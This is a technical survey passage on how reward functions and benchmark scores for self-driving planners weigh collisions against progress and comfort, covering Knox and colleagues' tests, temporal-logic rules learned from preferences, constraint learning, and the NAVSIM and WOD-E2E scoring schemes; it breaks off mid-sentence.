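The crash penalty has to equal the reward per kilometre times the distance people want between crashes. The 2017 town reward gives about one point per metre, or 1,000 per kilometre. Its crash penalty would have to be 2 million points to require even the drunk teenager's 2,000 km between crashes, and 75 million to require the sober teenager's record.

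### Cars that learn not to move

Designers kept penalties small so that policies would keep driving early in training. A new policy crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, the quickest way to improve the score is to stop moving. A stationary car gathers no more driving experience, so training may never get it moving again. With a penalty of 2 million points per crash and a reward of 1,000 points per kilometre, a policy that crashes every 100 metres would have to drive 20,000 times as far between crashes before driving scored better than parking.

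Researchers have reported driving rewards that make a car too cautious or keep it from moving at all. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns that a badly chosen weight can leave the vehicle at zero speed. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several driving rewards, including those of two systems that learned only from penalties, and notes that standing still is often the best strategy under such a reward. Those two systems are weaker evidence than another in the same comparison, because a reward that gives no credit for driving favors standing still however well the car can drive. The other system had a reward for smooth driving, but large safety penalties outweighed its other terms and the car was often too cautious. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the problem can arise because penalties may make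 the learner's estimate of future reward too pessimistic unless it also receives enough positive signals early on.

Choosing weights by trial and error probably made the penalties even smaller. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them this way until the policy drove satisfactorily. They would have been unlikely to keep a penalty that left the car parked, even if it reflected exactly how bad people think collisions are.

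Knox and colleagues reply that difficulty in training is no reason to change the goal. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision weight that is raised to its true value as the policy improves. Because the leniency is temporary, the final reward still ranks policies as people would. In the example, the penalty would have to stay below 100 points while the car crashes every 100 metres, and could reach 2 million only once the car drives 2,000 km between crashes. The multiplier in constrained methods instead rises for as long as the policy crashes too often.

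Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, applied a version of this to driving on rough terrain. They started with mild penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raised them steadily over the first 2% of training, partly to keep the car from learning to stand still. They trained the policy entirely in simulation. It then drove two real vehicles a total of 17.3 km around a 3 km test track, at up to 33.6 km/h, without human intervention. So a policy can learn to drive under a rising penalty, but the test was too short to tell us much about rare crashes. A car that crashed every 6 km on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving 17.3 km without a crash.

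Their schedule raises the penalty according to training time rather than the car's crash rate, so with a much larger final value, the penalty could rise faster than a slow learner can adapt. Other schedules may even weaken the penalty's effect. *CORAL* (2026) gradually introduces a large penalty for running red lights, as Knox and colleagues would recommend, but it also multiplies the bonus for reaching the destination by $1 + 0.4k$ in training stage $k$. Unless the crash penalty grows at least as fast as the bonus, a higher crash risk per trip is worth taking in later stages than in earlier ones.

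### Pricing a collision in money

A gradual increase still needs a final value. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money, as the expected change in net profit for everyone the drive affects. Nobody would then need to pick weights by hand. Fuel and repairs already have prices, and for other effects one could ask what people would pay to gain or avoid them.

Governments already put a dollar value on preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life is the total amount that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one prevented death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation gives that figure for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from the $11.6 million for 2020 that Knox and colleagues cite. The department explains in *Economic Values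 Used in Analyses* that it also puts a value on injuries and travel time when it assesses proposed rules. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, the department notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel, which is the same trade-off between safety and travel time as when a car brakes.

In the pedestrian example, braking loses 5 points of comfort. If a passenger would pay $1 for those points and the collision is fatal, the penalty should be 14.2 million times 5, or 71 million points, and the smooth policy then scores higher only if its collision risk is below one in 14.2 million. The penalty of 5 million points, which allows a risk of one in a million, would be right only if going from half to perfect smoothness for ten seconds were worth $14.20, and few passengers would pay that much.

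Most crashes kill nobody, so the average crash costs far less. If one crash in 142 killed one person and the rest did no harm, the average cost would be 100,000 dollars. If each kilometre is worth one dollar more to the people involved than staying parked, the formula $c/g$ requires 100,000 km per crash. That is a little better than the sober teenager's record and about 100,000 times stricter than LeTS-Drive. All the inputs except the value of a life are invented, but even if the invented ones were wrong by a factor of ten, the answer would be far closer to human driving than any of the nine rewards.

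The method has gaps. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, a court appearance or prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one unit. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks, and people judge small risks badly. Adding up the effects on everyone also allows a passenger's comfort to offset a pedestrian's risk. The pedestrian gets nothing in return and might reasonably object, however high a price the method puts on that risk.

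### Later rewards and learned ones

Designers still write driving rewards by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a reward that is negative on collision and zero otherwise as the simplest way to include safety, and cites twelve earlier works that use it. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that safety terms in earlier rewards were too simple for real traffic. A more detailed term can distinguish a near miss from a safe pass, but designers still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to progress.

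*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) cites the review but still uses a small penalty. A completed route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1. A crash halfway therefore scores 49 and a parked car 0, so this reward fails the first test. The penalty is deliberately low so that the policy isn't punished for starting to drive early in training. A car that crashes also loses the points it could still have earned on the route, which gives it a further reason to avoid collisions. In simulation, the trained policy had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than an earlier system called Roach, though it had also trained on 30 times as much data. This suggests that a reward can fail the test and still teach a car to avoid collisions. But no level of danger would make parking the better choice under this reward, so somebody else has to decide when the car shouldn't drive.

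For crossing junctions, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 50 for a collision and a reward of 100 for arriving. On these two terms alone, the reward function passes the first test, because a crash scores −50 and a parked car scores 0. Its indifference point is $p = 1/3$, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car gets across more than one time in three. Other terms shift this figure, including a penalty at every step for being far from the destination.

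*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trains simulated cars in traffic made up of copies of the same policy. A car earns 0.25 points per waypoint and loses $C(1 + 0.1v)$ points for hitting another vehicle, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $C$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 so that the cars behave differently. Even with $C = 1$, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second loses only 2 points, the reward for eight waypoints. A car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes at that speed therefore scores higher than one that never sets off. Random weights are a sensible way to get varied traffic, but they don't represent anyone's view of how bad a collision is.

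Knox and colleagues recommend the same tests for rewards learned from people. They consider it unacceptable to trust such a reward blindly where safety is at stake, but nobody has the true reward for driving to compare it with. The tests offer a partial check. For example, a tester could run the learned model on a crash, a parked car and a safe arrival, and compare the total rewards.

This test is harder to apply to a reward model fitted only to clips of equal length, because the labels don't determine the model's zero point. Suppose such a model gives the returns of the worked example, −10, −5 and 10, for drives that last 250, 1,000 and 500 steps. Adding 0.01 to the reward for every step would fit the labels just as well, but it would change the returns to −7.5, 5 and 15 and move the indifference point from 0.83 to 1.75 km per crash. Someone therefore has to set the zero before applying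 the test, for instance by deciding what a second of standing still is worth.

Comparing two drives and a gamble also covers only a small sample of what a reward has to rank. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) generalises the idea with a score for how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. The person ranks distributions over drives, so the list could include a policy that crashes once in a thousand trips alongside a car that stays parked. The paper warns that the score can mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the score from tuning rewards to learning them.

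## Driving preferences learned under fixed safety rules

Comparisons can show whether a passenger likes to brake early or late, but they cannot determine how large a collision penalty should be. A designer can therefore use comparisons to learn only driving style, and define safety with written rules. A drive that breaks a rule then ranks below every drive that keeps it, however smooth the ride, and nobody has to choose a value for $c$. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. They point out that drivers sometimes prefer to roll through a stop sign, which is illegal, so a car that learned from preferences alone might do the same.

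### A traffic rule that yields a number

The rules are formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of measured quantities, such as position and speed, and at which times. The rule for the crossing is

$$\Box\Big[(p \wedge x \le x_{\text{cross}}) \Rightarrow \big((x \le x_{\text{cross}})\ \mathcal{U}\ \neg p\big) \wedge (v \le v_{\text{lim}})\Big],$$

where $x$ is the car's position, $v$ its speed, and $p$ is true while a pedestrian is present. In words: at all times ($\Box$), if there is a pedestrian and the car has not yet passed the crossing, the car must stay behind it until ($\mathcal{U}$) the pedestrian has gone, and must not exceed the speed $v_{\text{lim}}$.

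The logic also measures by how much a drive keeps or breaks this rule, a quantity called robustness. Each condition has a margin. For example, a car 4 metres short of the crossing has a margin of 4, and a car 1 metre past the line has a margin of −1. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest. The drive kept the rule if the final number is positive and broke it if the number is negative.

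Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies the margins by positive weights before taking the smallest or largest. While somebody is crossing, the rule reduces to two conditions, staying behind the line and staying under the speed limit. With a limit of 5 metres per second, three invented drives might score as follows.

| Drive | Smallest distance margin (m) | Smallest speed margin (m/s) | Unweighted score | Score with distance weighted 0.2 |
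|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays well back, up to 4 m/s | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Creeps close, up to 2 m/s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Stops 1 m past the line | −1 | 4 | −1 | −0.2 |

Without weights, the car that creeps close ranks first, but that ranking is arbitrary because it compares metres with metres per second. With a weight of 0.2 on distance, the car that stays well back ranks first. A smaller weight makes distance matter more here because the score is the smallest of the weighted values. The third drive comes last both times. Multiplying by a positive weight never changes a sign, so no choice of weights can rank a drive that breaks the rules above one that follows them.

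The stop-sign rule requires a speed of exactly zero, so its margin can never be positive and even a perfect stop would score 0. Karagulle and colleagues replaced this requirement with an indicator worth plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is not. The remaining conditions then determine the ranking of lawful stops.

To fit the weights, they drew 1,000 random sets of values between 0 and 1 and kept the set that put the most pairs in the order the viewer had chosen. This range is sufficient because rescaling all the weights together doesn't change the ranking. If a viewer prefers a rolling stop to a full one, no weights can reproduce that answer, and the pair counts as a mismatch like any other.

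### Two studies with eight participants

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on people aged 25 to 35, eight for each situation. They simulated 100 lawful drives per situation and made 50 pairs of drives different enough for people to tell apart. Each participant chose the better drive in every pair. The researchers fitted each model to 35 of a participant's answers, used it to predict the other 15, and repeated this for ten random splits.

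The researchers compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine (a standard classifier). Both received a description of each drive that included the rule's unweighted score. For only one participant and only the stop sign, the researchers also paired lawful drives with simulated violations and counted how often each model favoured the lawful drive.

| Method | Stop sign: answers predicted | Crossing: answers predicted | Lawful drive favoured, no violations in training | Lawful drive favoured, 50 violations in training |
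|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted logic, gradient search | 72.4% | too slow to run | not tested | not tested |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

With so few participants, differences of one to three points in the first two columns mean little. They do suggest that fixing the rules does not reduce accuracy, at least when all the drives are lawful.

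The 40% and 31% are more striking because random choice would have favoured the lawful drive half the time. Neither model had seen a violation in training, and apparently neither learned from lawful drives alone that a negative rule score was bad. Adding 50 simulated violations largely solved the problem. But as Karagulle and colleagues note, realistic violations are not always available, and even a perfect result on 50 test pairs does not guarantee the same result on other pairs.

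The weighted formula's 100% follows from the formula itself, so it is not really a finding. A Bradley–Terry model would also reach 100% if a program first checked the rule and used the model only to rank lawful drives. The weighted formula's advantage over such a filter is that existing control software can take it as input and generate drives that keep the rule and suit the passenger, although the 2023 paper leaves that step to later work.

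### How much style a rule can express

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) fitted the weights to five comparisons and used them to generate a path for a simulated robot that had to visit several regions and avoid another. Reversing one answer visibly changed the path.

They also replaced random search with an exact method. The search is hard because the weights multiply the margins. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums and does not change which of several positive numbers is smallest. After they remove the parts of the formula that cannot affect the score, they can use a standard solver to look for the best possible weights.

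Weights that fit past races better did not always give better predictions. In a test on Formula 1 results, the researchers fitted a formula to the Monza races of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and used it to rank the cars in the 2025 race. Counting cars that failed to start or finish, the solver put 85.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with an average of 78.8% for random search. Without those cars, the figures were 81.7% and 82.5%. Changing the formula had a larger effect. When the researchers left out the condition on lap times, the solver's accuracy on the earlier races rose from 85.3% to 90.2%, but its accuracy on the 2025 race, counting all cars, fell to 64.7%.

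So whoever writes the formula also limits which preferences can be learned. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit. One of its examples has two conditions, which could be the distance and speed conditions at the crossing. Four lawful drives have margins of 8 and 1/8, 2 and 1/2, 1/2 and 2, and 1/8 and 8. The two weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings, and all seven put one of the extreme drives, the first or the fourth, last. The formula therefore cannot represent a passenger who likes to wait far back or to creep up very slowly, and dislikes anything in between.

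The remedy is to write the rule as "the rule, or the same rule." This leaves its meaning unchanged but adds weights, which let the formula produce all 24 rankings. Joining the two copies with "and" adds just as many weights but doesn't help at all. An engineer who checks only that a formula states the law correctly would not notice the difference.

### A limit that survives a change of goal

A designer can also write down the goal and learn the limits from people. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) did this in a simulator with a three-lane road. The written goal was to drive at a certain speed, and the limit was on a weighted total of unwanted behaviour over a drive of 20 steps. Getting too close to another car had the highest weight (0.8), followed by driving backwards (0.5), leaving the road and speeding (0.3 each),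 straying from the lane (0.05) and pointing the wrong way (0.02). A drive was acceptable if its total was at most 1, so a car that did nothing else wrong could speed for three steps but not for four.

The researchers compared this limit with a penalty that subtracts $\lambda$ times the same total from the reward. They tested both in two variants of the original situation. In the first, the car had to pull over to the right. In the second, the goal stayed the same but three vehicles blocked the road. The penalty from the original situation was too strong for pulling over, so the car did not complete the task. On the blocked road, the same penalty was too weak, and the car tried to force its way between the vehicles. With the limit, the car pulled over in the first variant and stopped in the second without any adjustment.

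An invented example shows why one penalty cannot do both. Each situation offers two options, and each option has a reward and a total amount of unwanted behaviour.

| Situation | Cautious option | Other option | Better choice under a limit of 1 | Values of $\lambda$ that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up speed | reward 8, total 0.5 | reward 10, total 1.5 | cautious | above 2 |
| Pull over | stay in lane: 0, 0 | pull over: 2, 0.9 | pull over | below 2.2 |
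| Blocked road | stop: 0, 0 | push through: 10, 2 | stop | above 5 |

A penalty of 2.1 works in the first two situations but fails on the blocked road, where pushing through earns the car 5 points of reward for each unit of unwanted behaviour. A penalty of 6 prevents this but also keeps the car from pulling over. The right $\lambda$ depends on how much the car can gain from unwanted behaviour, which changes with the goal and the traffic, while the limit depends only on how much unwanted behaviour people accept.

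In the simulator, too, each situation needed its own $\lambda$. Even with the smallest $\lambda$ that kept it within the limit, the car earned less reward than with the constrained solution. One likely reason is that a penalty lowers the reward for all unwanted behaviour, including the amount the limit permits.

This comparison used the true weights for both versions, so it supports writing preferences as limits but doesn't show how well people could teach them. Lindner and colleagues tested the learning with simulated answers. Their algorithm starts with a list of ready-made driving programs and requests feedback on whether particular ones are acceptable. It keeps a range of plausible totals for each program and drops those that are almost certainly over the limit, or that earn less than one already known to be acceptable. The next questions are about the programs that remain uncertain.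 The version with a theoretical guarantee needed about 100,000 answers. Narrowing the ranges by hand reduced this to about 1,000, and the algorithm still found the right program in the tests. At five seconds per answer, 100,000 answers would take a person 139 hours and 1,000 would take 83 minutes.

The limit also has weaknesses. It applies only to the total, so a car that otherwise behaves well may come rather close to another car for one step. A total of 1 also allows a lower average per step on a drive of 2,000 steps than on one of 20, so someone would have to adjust the limit for longer trips.

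### Limits inferred from safe drives

Recordings of careful drivers also contain information about safety limits, and collecting it doesn't require anyone to answer questions. But each driver also has other goals, such as turning left or arriving early, which are not recorded. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to infer shared limits without knowing these goals.

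Lindner and colleagues describe each driver's behaviour by its average totals, for instance of speeding or of distance from other cars. If two drivers each stay within a limit on average, so does a car that imitates one of them, chosen by coin toss before each trip. Any mixture of safe drivers is therefore safe. The algorithm permits these mixtures and any other way of driving that has the same average totals, and searches among them for the behaviour that best serves a new goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviours could be guaranteed safe from the recordings alone.

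The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour is optimal. To carry safety over to a new goal, it would need a penalty that all the drivers share. But the paper proves that, as in the invented table, such a penalty may not exist, even if everyone's goals are known.

In a simulated junction, the researchers generated recordings of cars turning left and right, inferred the limits from them, and then tested those limits on a car going straight on. They also inferred limits among very defensive drivers and tested them among very aggressive ones. The inferred limits kept the car safe in both tests, and with about 200 recordings it also performed well. Cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and didn't keep safe distances when these conflicted with the goal. They broke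 the limits far more often when the goal changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Copying the recorded drivers worked best as long as nothing changed, but it performed badly with the new goal and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

With few recordings, the permitted region was sometimes so small that the search found no way to drive within it. The car then stayed in front of the junction, where it was safe but received no reward.

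The method also depends entirely on the recordings being safe. A single reckless driver among the 200 would enlarge the permitted region, and adding careful drivers would not shrink it. Estimating the averages also takes many drives. According to the paper's bound, a tolerance ten times tighter requires about a hundred times as many recorded drives per driver, so ruling out rare crashes takes a very large number of recordings.

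### Missing, disputed and conflicting rules

A written rule protects people only from the dangers it mentions. The stop-sign formula in the 2023 study contains only the car's position and speed, so a car could satisfy it and still hit a cyclist. The crossing formula includes the pedestrian, but only through the signal $p$. If the car's cameras miss her, $p$ is false, the rule does not constrain the car, and a drive that runs her over gets a positive score. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their method needs experts to write the formulas, and suggest that language models might translate them from plain English.

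Raters may also disagree with a rule. The method overrules them by design, and the 2025 paper reasonably argues that learning from people's preferences could be fatal when they cannot judge safety reliably. But sometimes the rater is right, for example when a police officer is waving traffic past a stop sign. If many raters reject the same lawful behaviour, someone should probably review the rule, and could start with the pairs of drives for which no weights reproduce the raters' choices. The two human studies could not produce such disagreement, since every drive participants saw was lawful.

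The hardest case is when the car has to break some rule. If a child runs into the road, the car may be able to avoid her only by crossing a solid line. Every option then has a negative score, and the weights determine which option ranks highest, even though they were learned from comparisons of lawful drives. In the crossing example, with distance weighted 0.2, a car that stops 2 metres past the line scores −0.4. A car that stays behind the line but drives 1 metre per second too fast scores −1. The formula therefore ranks entering an occupied crossing above slight speeding. This order would be reversed without the weights, which reflect a passenger's earlier preference for cars that wait further back.

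Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a more deliberate answer in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly a drive violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. With "do not hit people" above "do not cross solid lines", the car crosses the line to avoid the child. A rulebook resembles a lexicographic order, except that designers may leave some rules unranked. Two drives can then be incomparable until somebody adds a priority, which can be done without changing any existing strict preference.

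A rulebook could be combined with weights learned from people's comparisons by using the weights to rank only the drives that break no rule. The rulebook's priorities would rank the drives that do break rules, regardless of how a passenger likes the car to brake. Someone would still have to write those priorities, and people may disagree about them as much as about the rules.

When outcomes are uncertain, ranked rules also share the weakness of a lexicographic order, since even a tiny difference in collision risk outweighs every lower rule. Designers can avoid this by ignoring differences below a threshold, but they then have to decide what difference in risk is negligible.

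## Driving planners scored so that a collision cancels comfort

Developers can also apply written rules through a score, without changing the planner itself. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a path, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Developers use scores to train and compare these planners. The hand-written rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed added a safety term to the other terms, but several recent driving scores multiply by it, so a path that hits somebody scores 0 however smooth it is. Developers then don't have to choose a collision penalty for a single path. They face that choice again when they average scores over many scenes, because high scores in some scenes can offset a collision in another.

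### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) tests planners on recorded drives through real traffic. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while everybody else repeats what they did in the recording, even if the car is now in their way. A program then calculates five terms between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
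- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress along the route with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

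The PDM score (PDMS), named after a planner called the Predictive Driver Model, combines them:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

Three invented results show the effect of multiplying. The last column is a purely additive score that gives NC and DAC a weight of 5 each and divides the total by 22. All three cars stay on the road.

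| Path | NC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on smoothly, road clear | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Same path, runs into a braking car | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Brakes late and hard, stops just short of that car | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The additive score ranks the collision above the narrow escape. A weight above 12 for NC would prevent this for every pair of paths that stay on the road, much as a penalty above 10 ranked all the ten-second clips correctly. Multiplying by NC instead removes the need to work out a large enough weight.

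Scoring a collision as zero doesn't settle how much risk a planner may take. Suppose a cautious path brakes hard at once, covers a fifth of the possible distance and keeps well clear of other cars. It fails the comfort check and scores 0.5. The smooth path scores 11/12 if the road stays clear and 0 if it ends in a collision, so its expected score is higher whenever the probability of a collision is below 5/11, or about 45%. The collision penalty of 11 points in the pedestrian example allowed the same risk.

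A multiplied penalty can also leave part of the score intact. The driving score for CARLA, a widely used simulator, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, as Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*. If the factor for a collision were 0.6, a car that finished the route with one collision would score 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a car that drove half the route without an infraction.

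The later version of NAVSIM extends the formula, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes as

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TL} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

Driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and running a red light (TL) now reduce the whole score, while lane keeping (LK) and an additional comfort term (EC) join the average. *PlanWAM* (2026) also describes a rule that sets a term to 1 for the planner if the recorded human driver scored 0 on it. This is sensible if the human had to leave the lane to get past an obstacle. But if a wrongly drawn outline makes the human appear to have hit something, the planner can collide in that scene without penalty.

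The new version also tests planners in two stages, with 450 situations in the first and 5,462 in the second. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the best score on its leaderboard in March 2026 was 56.6 out of 100. The paper discourages the common practice of applying the new formula to the old test scenes and calling the result a NAVSIM v2 score.

### Preference pairs made from the driving score

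A planner that only copies human drivers can miss the difference between a safe error and a dangerous one. If the human brakes sharply behind another car, a path that ends two metres behind where the human stopped is harmless, but one that ends two metres ahead may hit that car. The usual training loss treats both errors alike. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a planner on human driving and the PDM score together.

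Their planner chooses from 8,192 paths, which the researchers obtained by grouping recorded human drives. For each path $a$ they measure its similarity to what the human did in that scene, $\text{Sim}(a)$, and simulate it to get its PDM score. The planner then learns to choose paths with probabilities proportional to

$$\text{Sim}(a)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(a).$$

A path that hits another car gets a target probability of 0, even if it is almost identical to the human's. Among the other paths, the score matters far more than similarity to the human's path. A path that scores 0.9 gets three times the target probability of an equally similar path that scores 0.3, and the worse path would need a similarity about 59,000 times as high to make up the difference.

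In the next stage, the researchers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model training that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with changes in the policy's own probabilities where the returns would be:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta (m_w - m_l)}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Here $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the values of $m$ for the preferred and the rejected path, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes the preferred path more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference.

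A program produces these pairs without anyone comparing clips. For each scene, it draws 1,024 paths from the policy and prefers the one with the highest combined value from the first stage. Among the paths with a PDM score below 0.3, it rejects the one closest to the human's path, so the policy learns from paths that look like normal driving but are dangerous. Pairs that rejected the lowest-value path would be too easy to teach the policy much.

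Shang and colleagues tested several versions on NAVSIM's test scenes. All figures are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Driving score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO with the lowest-valued path rejected | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
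| Both, then DPO with a human-like path rejected | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

The better pairs add 0.7 points to the overall score, but hardly any of the gain comes from fewer collisions. The threshold of 0.3 is also an imperfect test of danger. A path that hits a static object can score up to 0.5 if everything else is perfect, so the program would not reject it. A slow path that follows another car too closely can score 0.25 without hitting anything.

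On Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic reacts to the car, the same method completed only 30.6% of 220 routes in time and without a violation, slightly better than the earlier planners in the comparison. A score of 90 on four-second paths is therefore a poor guide to performance over a whole drive. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk, and that few people have access to the detailed simulators their method needs.

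A planner can also learn the multiplier. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to give each path a multiplier $c$ between 0 and 1. In the training data, paths that lead to a collision were labelled 0 and the path closest to the human driver's was labelled 1. The planner selects each path with probability proportional to $c\,e^{r}$, where $r$ is the path's reward for resembling human driving. At road junctions, this reduced the share of test scenarios ending in a collision from 29.6% to 22.9%.

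One reason why such a multiplier may not prevent more collisions is that

$$c\,e^{r} = e^{\,r + \log c},$$

so multiplying by $c$ is the same as adding a penalty of $-\log c$ to the reward. If the network gives a dangerous path a value of 0.01 instead of 0, the penalty is only 4.6 points, and a path that looks sufficiently human can overcome it. Only an exact 0 rules a path out, and the network's output function approaches 0 without reaching it.

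### A collision hidden in the average

NAVSIM calculates the PDM score for each scene and then averages over all scenes. Suppose planner X collides in 1% of scenes and scores 0.91 in the rest, while planner Y never collides and always scores 0.88. Planner X averages

$$0.99 \times 0.91 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.90$$

and ranks first. On the roughly 12,000 scenes of the standard test it would have caused about 120 collisions. It would stay ahead of Y until it collided in 3.3% of scenes.

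The collision still cancels comfort within its own scene, but in the average it counts as a loss of 0.91 points, which small improvements in other scenes can offset. If every scene were an ordinary four seconds of driving, a collision in one scene out of a hundred would mean one every 6 minutes and 40 seconds. NAVSIM's scenes are harder than that, because its developers removed those where a car could score above 0.8 by keeping its speed and heading constant. On the remaining scenes, that strategy averaged 22%, compared with 95% for the human drivers. A planner's collision rate on the road would therefore be lower, but the ranking of X and Y would still be wrong for anyone who cares mainly about collisions.

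In DriveDPO's results, training only on a driving score that drops to zero after a collision led to more collisions than training only on human driving. The version trained on the score lost 4.7 points on NC, compared with 2.4 for the version that imitated humans. Its overall driving score was still 4.7 points higher because it stayed on the road more often and made more progress. Shang and colleagues attribute the collisions to aggressive driving by a policy that had no human example to follow.

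A separate NC column shows this, but it isn't quite a collision rate. Hitting a static object removes only half of a scene's NC score, so an average of 98.5 could mean at-fault collisions in anything from 1.5% to 3% of scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that the overall score can't be recomputed from the column averages either. For the best DriveDPO version, putting the averages into the formula gives 88.2 instead of the actual overall score of 90.0. One likely reason is that several failures often occur in the same scene, where the score can fall to 0 only once.

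Developers could avoid the problem by setting a maximum collision rate and comparing average scores only among planners that stay below it. Checking that limit would require a large test, because even a planner with no collisions in 12,000 independent scenes could, at 95% confidence, still have a collision rate of one in 4,000. When language models are trained to limit the average harm of their answers, harmless answers can likewise offset a dangerous one.

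### Human ratings of rare situations

The PDM score also fails in situations that its terms don't describe. A car that swerves partly off the road to avoid a falling scooter gets 0, the same as if it had run into the scooter's rider. The simulator needs the position of everything the car might hit, which is hard to record for a flock of birds. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) raises these objections and proposes asking people to judge the driving instead. Its data set, from the self-driving company Waymo, contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as cyclists losing control or furniture lying on the road. Such situations made up about 0.03% of the distance in one search through 6.4 million miles of driving.

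For each situation, raters pick the moment when the danger first becomes visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and a program narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters then choose three clearly different paths, at least one of which must be a good response. Every path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a safety violation, a late reaction or breaking the law, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more when a path has several faults.

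These deductions give safety surprisingly little weight. Under the basic rule, a path whose only fault is a collision would get 8 points, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and also hesitates. Most collisions would probably also count as late reactions or legal violations, which would lower the rating to 6 or 4 before any further deduction. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so keeping dangerous paths below that threshold depends on raters' discretion.

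To score a planner, a program compares its path with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. At full speed, the planner's car may be up to 1.8 metres to the side of a rated path and 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five seconds and still receive that path's full rating. Outside this region the score falls quickly. With a relative error $e$, the distance divided by the permitted distance, it becomes

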